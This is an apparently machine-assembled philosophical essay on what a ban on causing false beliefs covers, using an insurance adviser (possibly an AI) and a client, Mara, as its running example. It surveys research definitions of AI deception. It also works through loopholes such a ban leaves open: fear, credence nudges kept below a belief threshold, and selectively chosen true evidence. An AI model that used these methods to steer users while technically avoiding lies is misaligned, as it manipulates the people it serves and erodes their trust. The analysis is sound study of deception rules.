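# Influencing people below the level of belief: credences, aliefs and subdoxastic states

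## What a ban on causing false beliefs forbids

Deception influences people through what they believe. Parents, professional bodies, courts and AI developers all make rules against it. At their core, many of these rules forbid agents to cause, or intend to cause, a false belief in someone else. We will call such a rule a false-belief ban.

States other than beliefs also affect what people do. A shopper may take a jar because it is at eye level, and a patient may put off a phone call out of dread, without either forming a new belief, true or false, about the jar or the call. Sub-belief influence changes what a person does or feels by changing some state other than a belief. A ban on causing false beliefs seems to permit such influence, but how much it permits depends on what counts as deceiving someone and, less obviously, on what counts as a belief.

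### The traditional definition of deception

Dictionaries define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains why many philosophers find this too broad. A white object that looks red in a certain light would count as a deceiver. So would Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and unintentionally leads him to expect a talk on C. S. Lewis. The traditional definition adds that the deceiver must cause the false belief intentionally, and must know or believe that it is false.

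That sentence has six parts: an agent, an intention, a target, a proposition, the proposition's falsity, and a resulting belief in it. Requiring an agent and an intention rules out the odd lighting and the unlucky Steffi. The target can be anything capable of belief, including a dog or an infant. The proposition must be a claim that could be true or false, which a pang of dread is not, because otherwise the target has nothing to be wrong about.

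Deceiving someone requires causing them to believe something false, so a lie can fail to deceive. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his captors that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking this untrue. By chance the comrade is there, so Ibbieta has lied but has not deceived them about where the man is. Sophie also lies without deceiving if she falsely tells Nicole that she has no homework and Nicole does not believe her. A careful ban therefore covers the intention to cause a false belief as well as the result.

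The definition covers any method. Kant's example is packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Wearing a wedding ring when unmarried also counts, as does making a true statement that implies something false. Some cases are disputed. Suppose Michael has no view on whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. The philosopher Thomas Carson counts this as deception, so he requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim. Others require the false belief to rest on evidence the deceiver has produced, which would exclude drugs and brain surgery.

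### Mara's policy, and a wider ban

Mara is deciding whether to renew an insurance policy that costs 400 and covers a loss of 20,000. The real probability of that loss during the policy's term is 1%, so her expected loss without cover is 0.01 × 20,000 = 200. On expected money alone, renewing would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 400/20,000, or 2%. It could still be sensible to pay double the expected loss if she could not absorb a loss of 20,000. The decision is close enough that outside influence could settle it. An adviser wants her to renew but is not allowed to cause her to hold a false belief.

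The ban forbids the adviser from telling Mara that the probability is 5%, and from covering the desk with old claim files so that she concludes claims have risen sharply. Quietly removing the page that gives the 1% figure is not deception on the traditional definition, provided that Mara forms no false belief as a result.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan took a broader view in a 1977 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length. They counted four outcomes as deception: the target gains a false belief, keeps a false belief, loses a true belief, or never gains a true belief. The first two are positive and the last two are negative. The deceiver may cause any of the four (commission) or merely allow it (omission), which makes eight varieties. Here they are with Mara as the target.

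| Outcome for Mara | The adviser causes it | The adviser allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Tells her the probability is 5% | Sees her misread 1% as 10% and stays silent |
| Keeps a false belief | Talks her out of checking a wrong figure | Leaves the wrong figure she arrived with uncorrected |
| Loses a true belief | Distracts her until she forgets the 1% | Sees a distraction coming and does nothing |
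| Never gains a true belief | Removes the page with the figure | Does not mention the figure |

The standard objection is that the negative varieties produce ignorance rather than error. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of old relationships, which leaves them ignorant but does not seem to deceive them. Chisholm and Feehan conceded that Augustine and Aquinas did not use the word "deception" for hiding the truth.

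This is persuasive as a point about the word, but someone drafting a rule has less reason to care about it. An adviser who removes the page may steer Mara as effectively as one who misstates what is on it, and a ban that adopts the wider list forbids both. The right-hand column is too broad, though. Every adviser leaves countless true things unsaid, so nobody could obey a rule against allowing a client to lack any true belief. A workable ban would probably include the whole column of things the adviser causes, but require the adviser to speak up only about facts that bear on the decision.

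But even the widest version of the list contains only gains, losses and gaps in belief. If Mara knows the price, the size of the loss and the 1%, and all her other beliefs are true, the adviser can still frighten her badly without producing any of the eight outcomes.

### What counts as a belief

That last claim assumes that fright does not change what a person believes, and whether this is true depends on what a belief is. Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. This attitude need not be conscious or serious. Most people believe that they have heads, though they seldom think about it. Beyond this, there are two main accounts of belief.

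Representationalists hold that a belief is a stored representation with the right content and the right function. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, a chapter of his 1983 book, the philosopher Stephen Stich illustrates one version by imagining a tiny screen in the head that displays sentences and keeps them up to date. If a surgeon could remove the screen without affecting thought or behaviour, the sentences would not be beliefs, even if they were accurate. But suppose a device scans the screen, finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and adds "Sven loves pasta". Suppose also that covering the line about Sven's nationality prevents the addition. The sentences would then function as beliefs. The actual hypothesis is that the brain holds something equivalent in a neural code.

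For dispositionalists, it doesn't matter whether a representation is stored in the mind. On the view Schwitzgebel describes in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, a person believes something when they have the relevant pattern of dispositions in behaviour, experience and thought. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to go there for one, say yes if asked, and feel surprised to find none. The feelings and silent thoughts matter because outward behaviour can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but never dares to say so. The private disapproval is a large part of what makes this a belief. The entry also describes Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. A dispositionalist can credit him with beliefs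 about filing deadlines whatever is inside his head, but a representationalist would first need to know what is in there.

The accounts can also disagree about ordinary cases. Suppose Mara read the 1% figure last year and took it in. She gives it correctly when asked and can calculate with it. Yet she lies awake over the loss, sets money aside as though it were due next month, and would not be surprised if it came. A representationalist can say that she believes the figure because it is stored and available for inference. A dispositionalist finds only part of the relevant pattern of dispositions, and may say that she neither quite believes it nor quite fails to. Schwitzgebel regards such "in-between" cases as a point in favour of dispositionalism; Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, deny that it has any such advantage. A representationalist could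 also use the models that Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) describe in *Belief*, on which the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments that need not agree. Mara might then believe that the loss is unlikely and also, in another fragment, that it is coming.

Suppose the adviser put her in this condition by frightening her, without changing the stored figure. On the simple stored-representation account, her beliefs have not changed, so the adviser has kept the rule. On the fragmented version, the adviser may well have caused a false belief. For a dispositionalist, the adviser has partly removed a true belief, which a ban that follows Chisholm and Feehan would at least partly cover. The scope of a false-belief ban is therefore unsettled until someone specifies which account of belief it relies on, and people who write such rules seldom do.

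### Why an AI system might work under such a ban

The adviser could equally be an AI system, and there are particular reasons for giving AI systems fixed prohibitions. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that it is hard to know what goals an advanced system has, and that we are far more confident that we would never want certain acts than that the system's goals are sound. If the system proposes such an act, its goals have most likely gone wrong, and an absolute constraint blocks the act whatever value the system assigns to it. Barrington's examples are mostly of killing, but there is a related argument for honesty. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that a system graded only on outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies. An AI adviser rewarded whenever its clients end up well insured would have a strong incentive to tell Mara 5%. The paper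 therefore treats honesty as a limit on how the system may pursue its objective, not as a good to be traded against it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly groups deceptive actions with unsafe and unethical ones as things its model should avoid. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, acknowledges that such rules are familiar and comparatively easy to build in, but argues that they do not guarantee safe behaviour. Barrington also warns that the wording of a prohibition matters, because a system forbidden only to kill may make people so miserable that they kill themselves. Similarly, an adviser forbidden only to misinform Mara may scare her instead.

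A stranger difficulty is that beliefs may not exist. Eliminative materialists hold that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a rough and badly mistaken theory of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* compares two ways in which a better theory can replace an older one. Physicists kept the concept of light by identifying it with a form of electromagnetic radiation, while modern accounts of mental disorder dropped demons because nothing in those accounts resembles a malevolent spirit. If beliefs turn out not to exist, as demons did, a ban on causing false beliefs forbids nothing.

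Few people will want to base a rule on that possibility, and Stich, who argued for the view in 1983, later moderated it. A milder version is harder to dismiss. The word "weed" refers to real plants, but it isn't a botanical category. A town can still fine people for their weeds, but a gardening robot that knew only botanical species would need a list of which plants count. Belief may be similar. If so, Mara and her adviser would understand the ban, but a system that understood people through a mature neuroscience would need someone to specify which changes in Mara's brain it covers.

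### How researchers define AI deception

Researchers who define deception for AI systems have mostly kept the false-belief wording. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines it as manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, describe signals that induce false beliefs to the system's benefit. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses Park and colleagues' definition as the behavioural baseline and reserves "deceit" for cases where the system misrepresents what it knows with intent to mislead.

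These writers disagree much more about the deceiver's mind than about the target's. Park and colleagues do not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) still requires intention and gives a formal test for it. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the proposition, and the deceiver does not share that belief (Carson's relaxed condition again).

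*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) borrows a psychological definition of human deception that covers concealing or fabricating "factual and/or emotional information" to create or maintain a belief that the deceiver considers false. Its version for language models drops emotional information, a small edit that shows attention has gone to facts. The change is smaller than it looks, because the original definition was already limited to creating or maintaining beliefs, but the new one also limits the means to factual information.

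Some definitions are narrower still. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) refers to attempts to mislead with untrue information. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a duty not to make statements the system knows are false, though it adds a duty to keep the system's client reasonably informed. A duty not to lie would, on its own, allow the adviser to go back to piling up claim files.

A few writers have loosened the wording in the other direction. The formal conditions given by Chen, Fang and colleagues require only that the target's belief differ from the system's own, even if the target's belief is true, so Ibbieta would count as a deceiver after all. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) trains models against "belief misalignment", and *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) judges answers against the aim of giving the user an accurate understanding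 of the situation. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, departs furthest. It counts a system as misrepresenting a claim if the system presents the claim as more settled or verified than the evidence supports, and it treats the misrepresentation as material if correcting it would plausibly change the user's understanding, reliance or decision. An adviser who told Mara that a disputed estimate was beyond dispute would fail this audit even if the estimate were correct. A ban on causing false beliefs might cover the same case indirectly, because Mara would falsely believe that the matter was closed.

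Most of these definitions would still let Mara's adviser influence her in many ways. Mara knows the price, the loss and the 1%, and the adviser may not change those beliefs. But the adviser could make her slightly less sure of the 1% figure, or mention a neighbour's ruined kitchen just before she signs. What else can the adviser do to get the renewal, and is any of it wrong?

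## Confidence that falls short of belief

The adviser could begin with how sure Mara is. Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a proposition a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0 is certain the proposition is false, someone at 1 is certain it is true, and someone at 0.5 thinks it as likely as not. Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* gives the example of Groucho, who is certain that he has a moustache, thinks Bulgaria will probably beat Azerbaijan at football (0.75), and thinks life on another planet is only slightly more likely than not (0.51).

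If Bulgaria lose, Groucho's credence of 0.75 in a Bulgarian win was less accurate than 0.5 and more accurate than 0.9, but it was not false in the way that a belief would have been. Applying a ban on causing false beliefs to Groucho's case therefore requires deciding when a credence amounts to a belief.

### From credence to belief

On the threshold view, a person believes a proposition when their credence in it is above a certain level, the belief threshold. There is no agreed level, but the examples here use 90%. The best-known difficulty comes from lotteries. If one of 1,000 tickets will win, a ticket-holder can be 99.9% confident that any given ticket will lose. On the threshold view, she then believes of each ticket that it will lose, though she also believes that one will win.

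Some philosophers conclude that belief is a different kind of attitude from confidence, however high. Quanbeck, in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, describes a belief as a commitment that settles a question, whereas a credence reflects how strongly the evidence seems to support an answer. On this view, the ticket-holder can be 99.9% confident of losing without believing it, because she is still waiting for the draw. Other theorists drop belief and keep only credences, which would leave a false-belief ban with nothing to prohibit, as eliminative materialism would. Still others hold that a credence is a belief about how probable something is, which would widen the ban considerably.

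### Changing a decision without changing a belief

Suppose Mara is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about expected money. She then renews only if her credence in the loss is above the 2% worked out earlier. At 1% she keeps her 400, but at 3% she expects to lose 600 without cover, so she pays. The adviser can therefore change her decision by raising her credence from 1% to 3%, which leaves her 97% confident that the loss will not happen. On the threshold view, she believes there will be no loss both before and after the adviser speaks.

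Mara can even go on believing the 1% figure. Suppose the adviser hints that her pipes may be of a faulty type, which would make the probability of the loss 41%. If she is then 95% confident that the 1% figure applies to her house and gives the faulty type the other 5%, her overall credence in the loss is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 41% = 3%. Her confidence in the 1% figure has fallen from near certainty to 95%, which is still above the threshold.

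Small shifts also add up. Statisticians track them with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Evidence of a given strength adds the same amount to the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, wherever the person starts. Suppose that each message in a series adds 0.3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35. A credence of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, and the 90% threshold is at +2.20. Fourteen messages raise the log-odds to 2.00 and the credence to 88%, and the fifteenth raises the credence past the threshold.

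| Messages received | Credence, starting from 10% | Credence, starting from Mara's 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 17% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 21% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 55% | 10% |
| 14 | 88% | 40% |
| 15 | 91% | 48% |
| 23 | 99% | 91% |

An agent can make its target nearly nine times as confident of a falsehood and still obey the ban, if it stops after fourteen messages. The fifteenth message breaks the ban, but it raises the credence by only three points, while the eighth raised it by more than seven. A ban on intending to cause a false belief would cover someone who planned all fifteen messages from the start, but not someone who planned to stop at fourteen. Mara renews after the third message, although she would not believe in the loss until the twenty-third.

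This arithmetic assumes that every message counts as fresh evidence. A sensible listener gives a source's tenth warning less weight than its first, so a real adviser would have to vary the messages or their apparent sources.

### Is raising someone's confidence deception?

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, think that someone can deceive merely by shifting another person's credence. A big bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it may create enough doubt that the opponent folds. They cite Chisholm and Feehan among earlier writers who allowed for this kind of deception.

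In 2010, Roy Sorensen raised a related puzzle about what he called knowledge-lies, in which the liar wants to stop someone from knowing the truth but does not expect to convince them of the falsehood. The adviser might invent a survey that puts Mara's risk at 5%. Mara doubts the survey, but she is no longer sure enough of the 1% figure to count as knowing it. Sorensen thought such lies did not deceive. According to Krauss's *Lying, risk and accuracy* (2017), Julia Staffel and Don Fallis replied that they do deceive in the interesting cases, because the victim becomes more confident of something false.

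*Knowledge‐lies re‐examined* (2017) defends Sorensen by redescribing the lies. On this account, the liar tries to make the victim distrust all testimony on the subject, without offering evidence for the falsehood. An adviser could do this to Mara by quoting so many conflicting figures that she stopped trusting any of them. She would then return to the guess she would have made without any figures. If that guess is 5%, her credence would have moved further than the adviser needed. On the traditional definition, the adviser has deceived her only if the adviser intended this result, but an adviser who wants the renewal has good reason to intend it.

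If the adviser counts as a deceiver because they raised Mara's confidence in a falsehood, then whether they deceived her depends partly on luck. If her pipes burst in March, the adviser will have raised her confidence in a truth, much as Ibbieta sent his captors to the right place. Krauss's account of why liars are to blame avoids this problem. When someone trusts a lie, their credence in the asserted proposition usually becomes less accurate. Krauss calls this increase in inaccuracy "epistemic damage" and blames liars for the damage they expect to do, since people with inaccurate credences tend not to get what they want. Speakers must use their own credences to estimate the damage, because it would be irrational to hold one credence while expecting another to be more accurate. An adviser whose credence is 1% and who expects Mara's to end up at 3% therefore expects to damage her, whether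 or not her pipes burst.

Belief plays no part in this explanation, and Krauss thinks that definitions of lying should not mention it either. Suppose a speaker has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain, too low to count as believing it, and says that it won't. A listener who trusts the speaker suffers a lesser degree of the same kind of harm as the victim of a lie. Krauss compares the usual definition of lying to a definition of theft as taking at least $100 worth of property, with no explanation of why taking $40 is different. Krauss proposes instead that a liar must expect the listener to become less accurate about the asserted proposition if the listener trusts them.

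Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, replies with three cases, illustrated here with two people and a shop. In the first, Anna is certain that the shop is closed, Ben is certain that it is open, and Anna tells him that it is open. She has lied, but she cannot have expected to do any damage because Ben was already certain. In the second, Ben is only 90% confident, so the same words push him a little further from the truth, and Krauss could call them a lie. It is odd that whether Anna lied should depend on Ben's remaining 10% of doubt. In the third, Anna and Ben are both 80% confident that the shop is open, and Anna says that it is. She expects Ben to become more than 80% confident, which is more confident than she thinks he should be. On Krauss's explanation, she is as blameworthy as a liar who expects to do the same damage, though she is trying to tell the truth.

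Marsili sides with Benton and requires only that a liar be more confident that the assertion is false than true. Marsili also considers words such as "probably" and "certainly", which indicate how confident a speaker is, and observes that people judge overstating confidence more harshly than understating it. Anna could have avoided the trouble by saying that the shop was probably open. An adviser who gives the loss a credence of 1% but tells Mara that it will probably happen is plainly insincere. But an adviser who correctly says that some houses on her street have faulty pipes has not lied on any of these definitions.

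Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, argue that deceiving someone under uncertainty requires covertly manipulating their response, but doesn't require adding a false premise to their reasoning. On this account, the adviser deceives Mara by secretly steering her to 3%, even if she believes nothing false in the process. An adviser who announced, "I earn a commission, and I will keep mentioning burst pipes until you sign," would manipulate her without deceiving her.

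Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, gives one example of manipulation without deception and one of deception without manipulation. In the first, Nicole's neighbour Isaac has felt worthless since a stroke. She needs a shelf, remembers how proud he was of his carpentry, and asks for his help to cheer him up. She manipulates him covertly by playing on his vanity and hiding her motive, but she really does need a shelf, and Cohen thinks it far-fetched to say that she deceives him. In the second, Smith is in a bad mood and wants to avoid a conversation, so he lies to a passer-by that he doesn't know the way to the market. Cohen thinks Smith doesn't play on the passer-by's psychology in the way typical of manipulation. If Cohen is right, a ban on covert manipulation would forbid what Nicole does, even though it is kind, but would permit Smith's lie.

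Nicole's case does less to excuse the adviser. Cohen clears Nicole because nobody expects neighbours to announce their motives, but accepts that withholding information can be deceptive where there is a clear expectation or a professional duty to provide it. Mara might reasonably expect a paid adviser to tell her about the commission.

### Credences as beliefs about probability

The argument so far has assumed that Mara's 3% confidence is not a belief. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that it is. On the traditional view, a person who is 3% confident of a loss has a weak attitude to the proposition that the loss will happen. Buchanan and Dogramaci make the number part of the proposition, so the person simply believes that there is a 3% chance of a loss. People normally report credences this way, by saying what someone thinks the chances are.

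They use "probability" to mean evidential probability, or how well a body of evidence supports a proposition. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin to decide whether the next coin will have two heads or two tails. The objective probability that the next coin lands heads is already 0 or 1, but the evidential probability is ½ for anyone who has not seen the first toss. Similarly, the evidence can support a 1% probability that Mara's pipes will burst even if they already contain the crack that will burst them. If it does, her belief that the chance is 3% is false. An adviser who intentionally gave her that belief has then deceived her on the traditional definition, so the ban does cover the shift.

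Whether the adviser has broken the ban can depend on whose evidence counts. Suppose the adviser covers the desk with old claim files, so that Mara's evidence really does support 3%. In an earlier version of the view, Andrew Moon and Elizabeth Jackson proposed in 2020 that a credence is a belief about what is probable given the believer's own evidence. Mara's belief would then be true, and the adviser would have complied with the ban. Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that anyone assessing a belief about probability should use their own total evidence. A regulator who has seen the whole claims record should therefore call Mara's belief false, however reasonable it was for her to hold it. But a regulator with new data next year would also have to reject as false a credence that an honest adviser had based on the best figures available at the time, and only the ban's requirement of intention would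 protect that adviser.

Buchanan and Dogramaci acknowledge that most epistemologists dismiss their view. One common objection is that it demands too much of believers, since a person can surely be fairly confident of rain without having the concept of evidence. They reply that the truth of a belief can depend on something the belief is not about, as when a child with no idea of time zones believes it is noon. But they accept that anyone with a credence must have a concept of chance, which is a problem for a ban on distorting credences. On the traditional definition of deception, people can deceive dogs and infants. If dogs and infants have no concept of chance, then on this view they have no credences to distort.

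The view may also make the ban too broad. If the evidence supports exactly 1%, credences of 0.9% and 1.1% are false beliefs too, and an adviser could hardly discuss Mara's house with her without risking giving her one. Buchanan and Dogramaci allow that evidence does not always fix a precise probability, so more than one credence may sometimes be acceptable. Anyone writing a rule would still have to say how far off a credence must be to matter.

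### What belief might add

A defender of the narrower ban could say that belief matters morally in a way that confidence does not. A debate about whether people can wrong each other merely by what they think offers some support for this. In an example from Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, a guest at a reception spills wine on a recovering alcoholic's sleeve. The alcoholic comes home sober, but their spouse smells the wine and believes that they have been drinking. Basu and Schroeder think that the belief itself wrongs the alcoholic, apart from anything the spouse says or does.

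James Fritz and Elizabeth Jackson reply that a high credence seems almost as bad. It would be little comfort to hear a spouse say "I don't fully believe it, but it's very probable." Yet the smell of wine is good evidence, so the high credence may be rational. If rational credences can wrong people, morality and rationality will often conflict, and Fritz and Jackson take this as a reason to doubt that beliefs can wrong people either. Quanbeck argues that belief and high credence do differ morally. A spouse who believes the worst treats the question as settled and has stopped looking for an innocent explanation, and the belief can amount to blame, whereas none of this is true of a spouse who only has a high credence. Quanbeck adds that where a credence does seem to wrong someone, it usually looks irrational as well, and the irrationality may be what is at fault.

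These writers discuss what believers owe to the people they think about, not what an adviser owes to Mara, but Quanbeck's point about closing a question applies here too. If the adviser convinces Mara that the loss is coming, she has no reason to check the figure again. With a credence of 3%, she still regards the question as open and may look it up. Causing a false belief therefore tends to keep the victim from finding out the truth, which is a good reason to treat it as worse than shifting a credence. It is a poor reason to permit the shift when Mara is about to sign, because still regarding the question as open will not get her 400 back.

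### Measuring accuracy

A rule could leave out belief and forbid agents to make people's credences less accurate. The best-known measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised to judge weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. If Mara's credence is 3% and there is no loss, she scores 0.03² = 0.0009. If the loss happens, she scores 0.97² = 0.9409.

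Nobody knows in advance whether the loss will happen, so the rule has to use the expected score. For a real probability *p* and a credence *c*, this is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*². With *p* at 1%, Mara's expected score is 0.0099 if her credence is 1% and 0.0103 if it is 3%. The adviser has made her score worse by 0.0004, the square of the two-point error. Convincing her that the loss was coming, with a credence of 90%, would have made it worse by 0.79, about 2,000 times as much.

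Such a rule needs some tolerance, because ordinary conversation often nudges credences slightly the wrong way, and any practical tolerance would be larger than 0.0004. Using the logarithmic score instead helps only a little. This score is the negative logarithm of the credence the person gave to what actually happened, and it is more sensitive to errors about rare events. The shift to 3% worsens Mara's score by 0.009, and a shift to 90% would worsen it by 2.2. Fallis and Lewis note that theorists have not settled which measure is correct, or whether only one is.

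The shift costs Mara much more money than these scores suggest. She pays 400 to avoid an expected loss of 200, so on average she is 200 worse off. If her house and her premium were both worth a thousand times as much, she would be 200,000 worse off on average, but the 0.0004 would stay the same. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines deception by how an audience interprets a message and damage by the consequences. The accuracy rule measures something close to deception but leaves out damage. A rule that measured only damage would leave out deception. It would allow the adviser to raise Mara's confidence from 1% to 1.9%, where she still declines to renew but one more nudge would change her mind.

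The accuracy rule handles the long series of messages better. Suppose the evidence supports 10% and the rule has a tolerance of 0.01, which allows an error of ten points. The third message brings the credence to 21% and breaks the rule, twelve messages before the target has a false belief. The rule works here only if someone adds up the messages' effects, since the first two messages pass the test.

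Benton's truthful Anna causes more difficulty. If she raises Ben's credence from 80% to 90%, she expects to worsen his score by 0.01, which is 25 times the damage that the adviser does to Mara. A liar who is certain that the shop is closed would do the same damage by lowering Ben's credence that it is closed from 10% to about 9.4%. A tolerance strict enough to rule out what Mara's adviser does would therefore also forbid Anna to state plainly what she thinks is probably true.

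Some harmful messages make credences more accurate. Fallis and Lewis define a misleading signal as one that makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They reject the philosopher Brian Skyrms's looser test, which counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of any false possibility. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and a spectator finds one cup empty. The spectator has learned something and has not been misled, even though the probability rises for both remaining cups, including the wrong one.

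But the same reasoning applies to a firefly's lure. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of the genus *Photinus* and eat the males that come. Once this pattern is stable, the signal rules out the possibility that no female is nearby and raises the probabilities of a mate and a predator in the same proportion. The male's probabilities become more accurate even when the signal comes from a predator. Fallis and Lewis accept that the signal is therefore sneaky but not deceptive.

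### Acting as if the loss were coming

Some AI researchers define belief by behaviour, which ties it to decisions again. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues introduced the definition, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* uses it in the formal test described earlier. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed it to be false. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, call this acceptance and describe it as acting as though certain.

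Mara would renew if she could observe that the loss was going to happen, and would let the policy lapse if she could observe that it was not. She renews when her confidence in the loss is 3%, so she meets both conditions and counts as believing that the loss will happen, although she is 97% confident that it won't. If the loss doesn't happen, the belief is false, and an adviser who intentionally caused the renewal without sharing the belief has deceived her. In effect, the definition places the belief threshold wherever the person's action changes, which for Mara is 2%.

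*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* applies the definition in this way to a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and can defend or retreat. An opponent wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller does best by always defending, and the opponent does best by attacking only after a retreat. A weak signaller therefore defends, and the opponent holds back and so counts as falsely believing that the signaller is strong. Yet the opponent's credence that the signaller is strong should be 0.9 both before and after seeing the defence, because a signaller who always defends reveals nothing about its strength. On this definition, an agent can deceive another without changing the other's confidence.

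Honest warnings are harder to classify. Suppose the real probability is 3%, Mara thinks it is 1%, and an honest adviser corrects her. She renews, and again she acts as though she had observed a loss that will probably not happen. Whether this is deception depends on whether the adviser also believes in the loss, in the same behavioural sense. Suppose the adviser can only warn or stay silent, and would warn if it observed a coming loss and stay silent if it observed none. By warning, it acts as though it had observed the loss, so it shares Mara's belief and does not deceive her. But an adviser that can choose its words says "3%", whereas it would have said that the pipes were going to burst if it had observed a coming loss. It does not believe in the loss, so its accurate warning counts as deception.

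So the more precisely an honest adviser can speak, the more easily it fails the test. Starace and colleagues' version has the same fault, because under it an algorithm that would behave differently if a proposition were true doesn't count as operating on that proposition. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* trains agents with a shield, a check that rejects any new policy that counts as deceptive in even one possible setting. Because of this fault, an adviser trained with such a shield might learn to withhold accurate warnings.

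The verdict on Mara also depends on what other actions the model allows her. If she can move her furniture upstairs, she would do so if she observed that a loss was coming, but not if she gave it a 3% chance. She would then no longer be acting as though she had observed the loss, so even the dishonest adviser would be cleared.

A change of proposition removes most of these problems. In the games that the definition was written for, a proposition describes the values of variables, so a modeller can add a variable for the level of risk and set it at either 1% or 3%. When the adviser tells Mara 3%, she acts as she would if she observed that the risk was 3%, whether or not she has furniture to move. If she had observed 1%, she would have let the policy lapse. Her belief is therefore false if the risk is really 1%, and the adviser has deceived her, but an adviser who honestly reports a 3% risk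 gives her a true belief and does nothing wrong. This is close to Buchanan and Dogramaci's proposal, but uses behaviour in place of their theory of what credences are. It also allows for small shifts, such as from 1% to 1.1%, because they do not change what Mara does. But a shift to 1.9% does not change what she does either, so an adviser who moves her to 1.9% today and to 3% tomorrow does not count as deceiving her until tomorrow.

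## True statements chosen to shift confidence

An adviser who says nothing false still chooses which facts Mara hears, and sometimes which facts anyone looks for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much this can influence even a listener who knows exactly what the adviser is doing. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction but must report honestly whatever the investigation finds.

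### The prosecutor and the judge

The judge begins with a credence of 30% that the defendant is guilty. She cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts if her credence is above 50%. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, but in the model she convicts.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, but he cannot alter or hide the results.

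If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders a perfect test, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. His best option is a test that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. Here is what happens to 100 defendants.

| | Test reports "guilty" | Test reports "innocent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 | 70 |
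| All defendants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Judge's credence in guilt | 50% | 0% | 30% on average |

Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" report are guilty, so the judge's credence in each one's guilt rises to 50% and she convicts them all. The conviction rate is 60%, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent.

She has made no mistake. She knows the test's error rate, and she knows that the prosecutor chose the test to get as many convictions as possible. She is 50% confident, as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence given evidence, requires. On the threshold view, she does not believe that any of the 60 is guilty, so she believes nothing false.

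The prosecutor also hasn't raised the judge's confidence on average. It is still 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Bayes' rule guarantees this for every test, because a judge who expected a test to raise her credence would already have reason to raise it. The prosecutor does control how that average is divided between cases. He gains from each rise to 50% and loses nothing from each fall to 0%, since she was going to acquit those defendants anyway. A report that made her 80% confident would be stronger than he needs, and he could produce such reports less often.

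The behavioural definition of belief also gives an odd result in this case. The judge convicts 30 innocent people just as she would if she had observed their guilt, and the prosecutor would seek a conviction whether or not they were guilty. By this definition he has deceived her, although she understands the test as well as he does.

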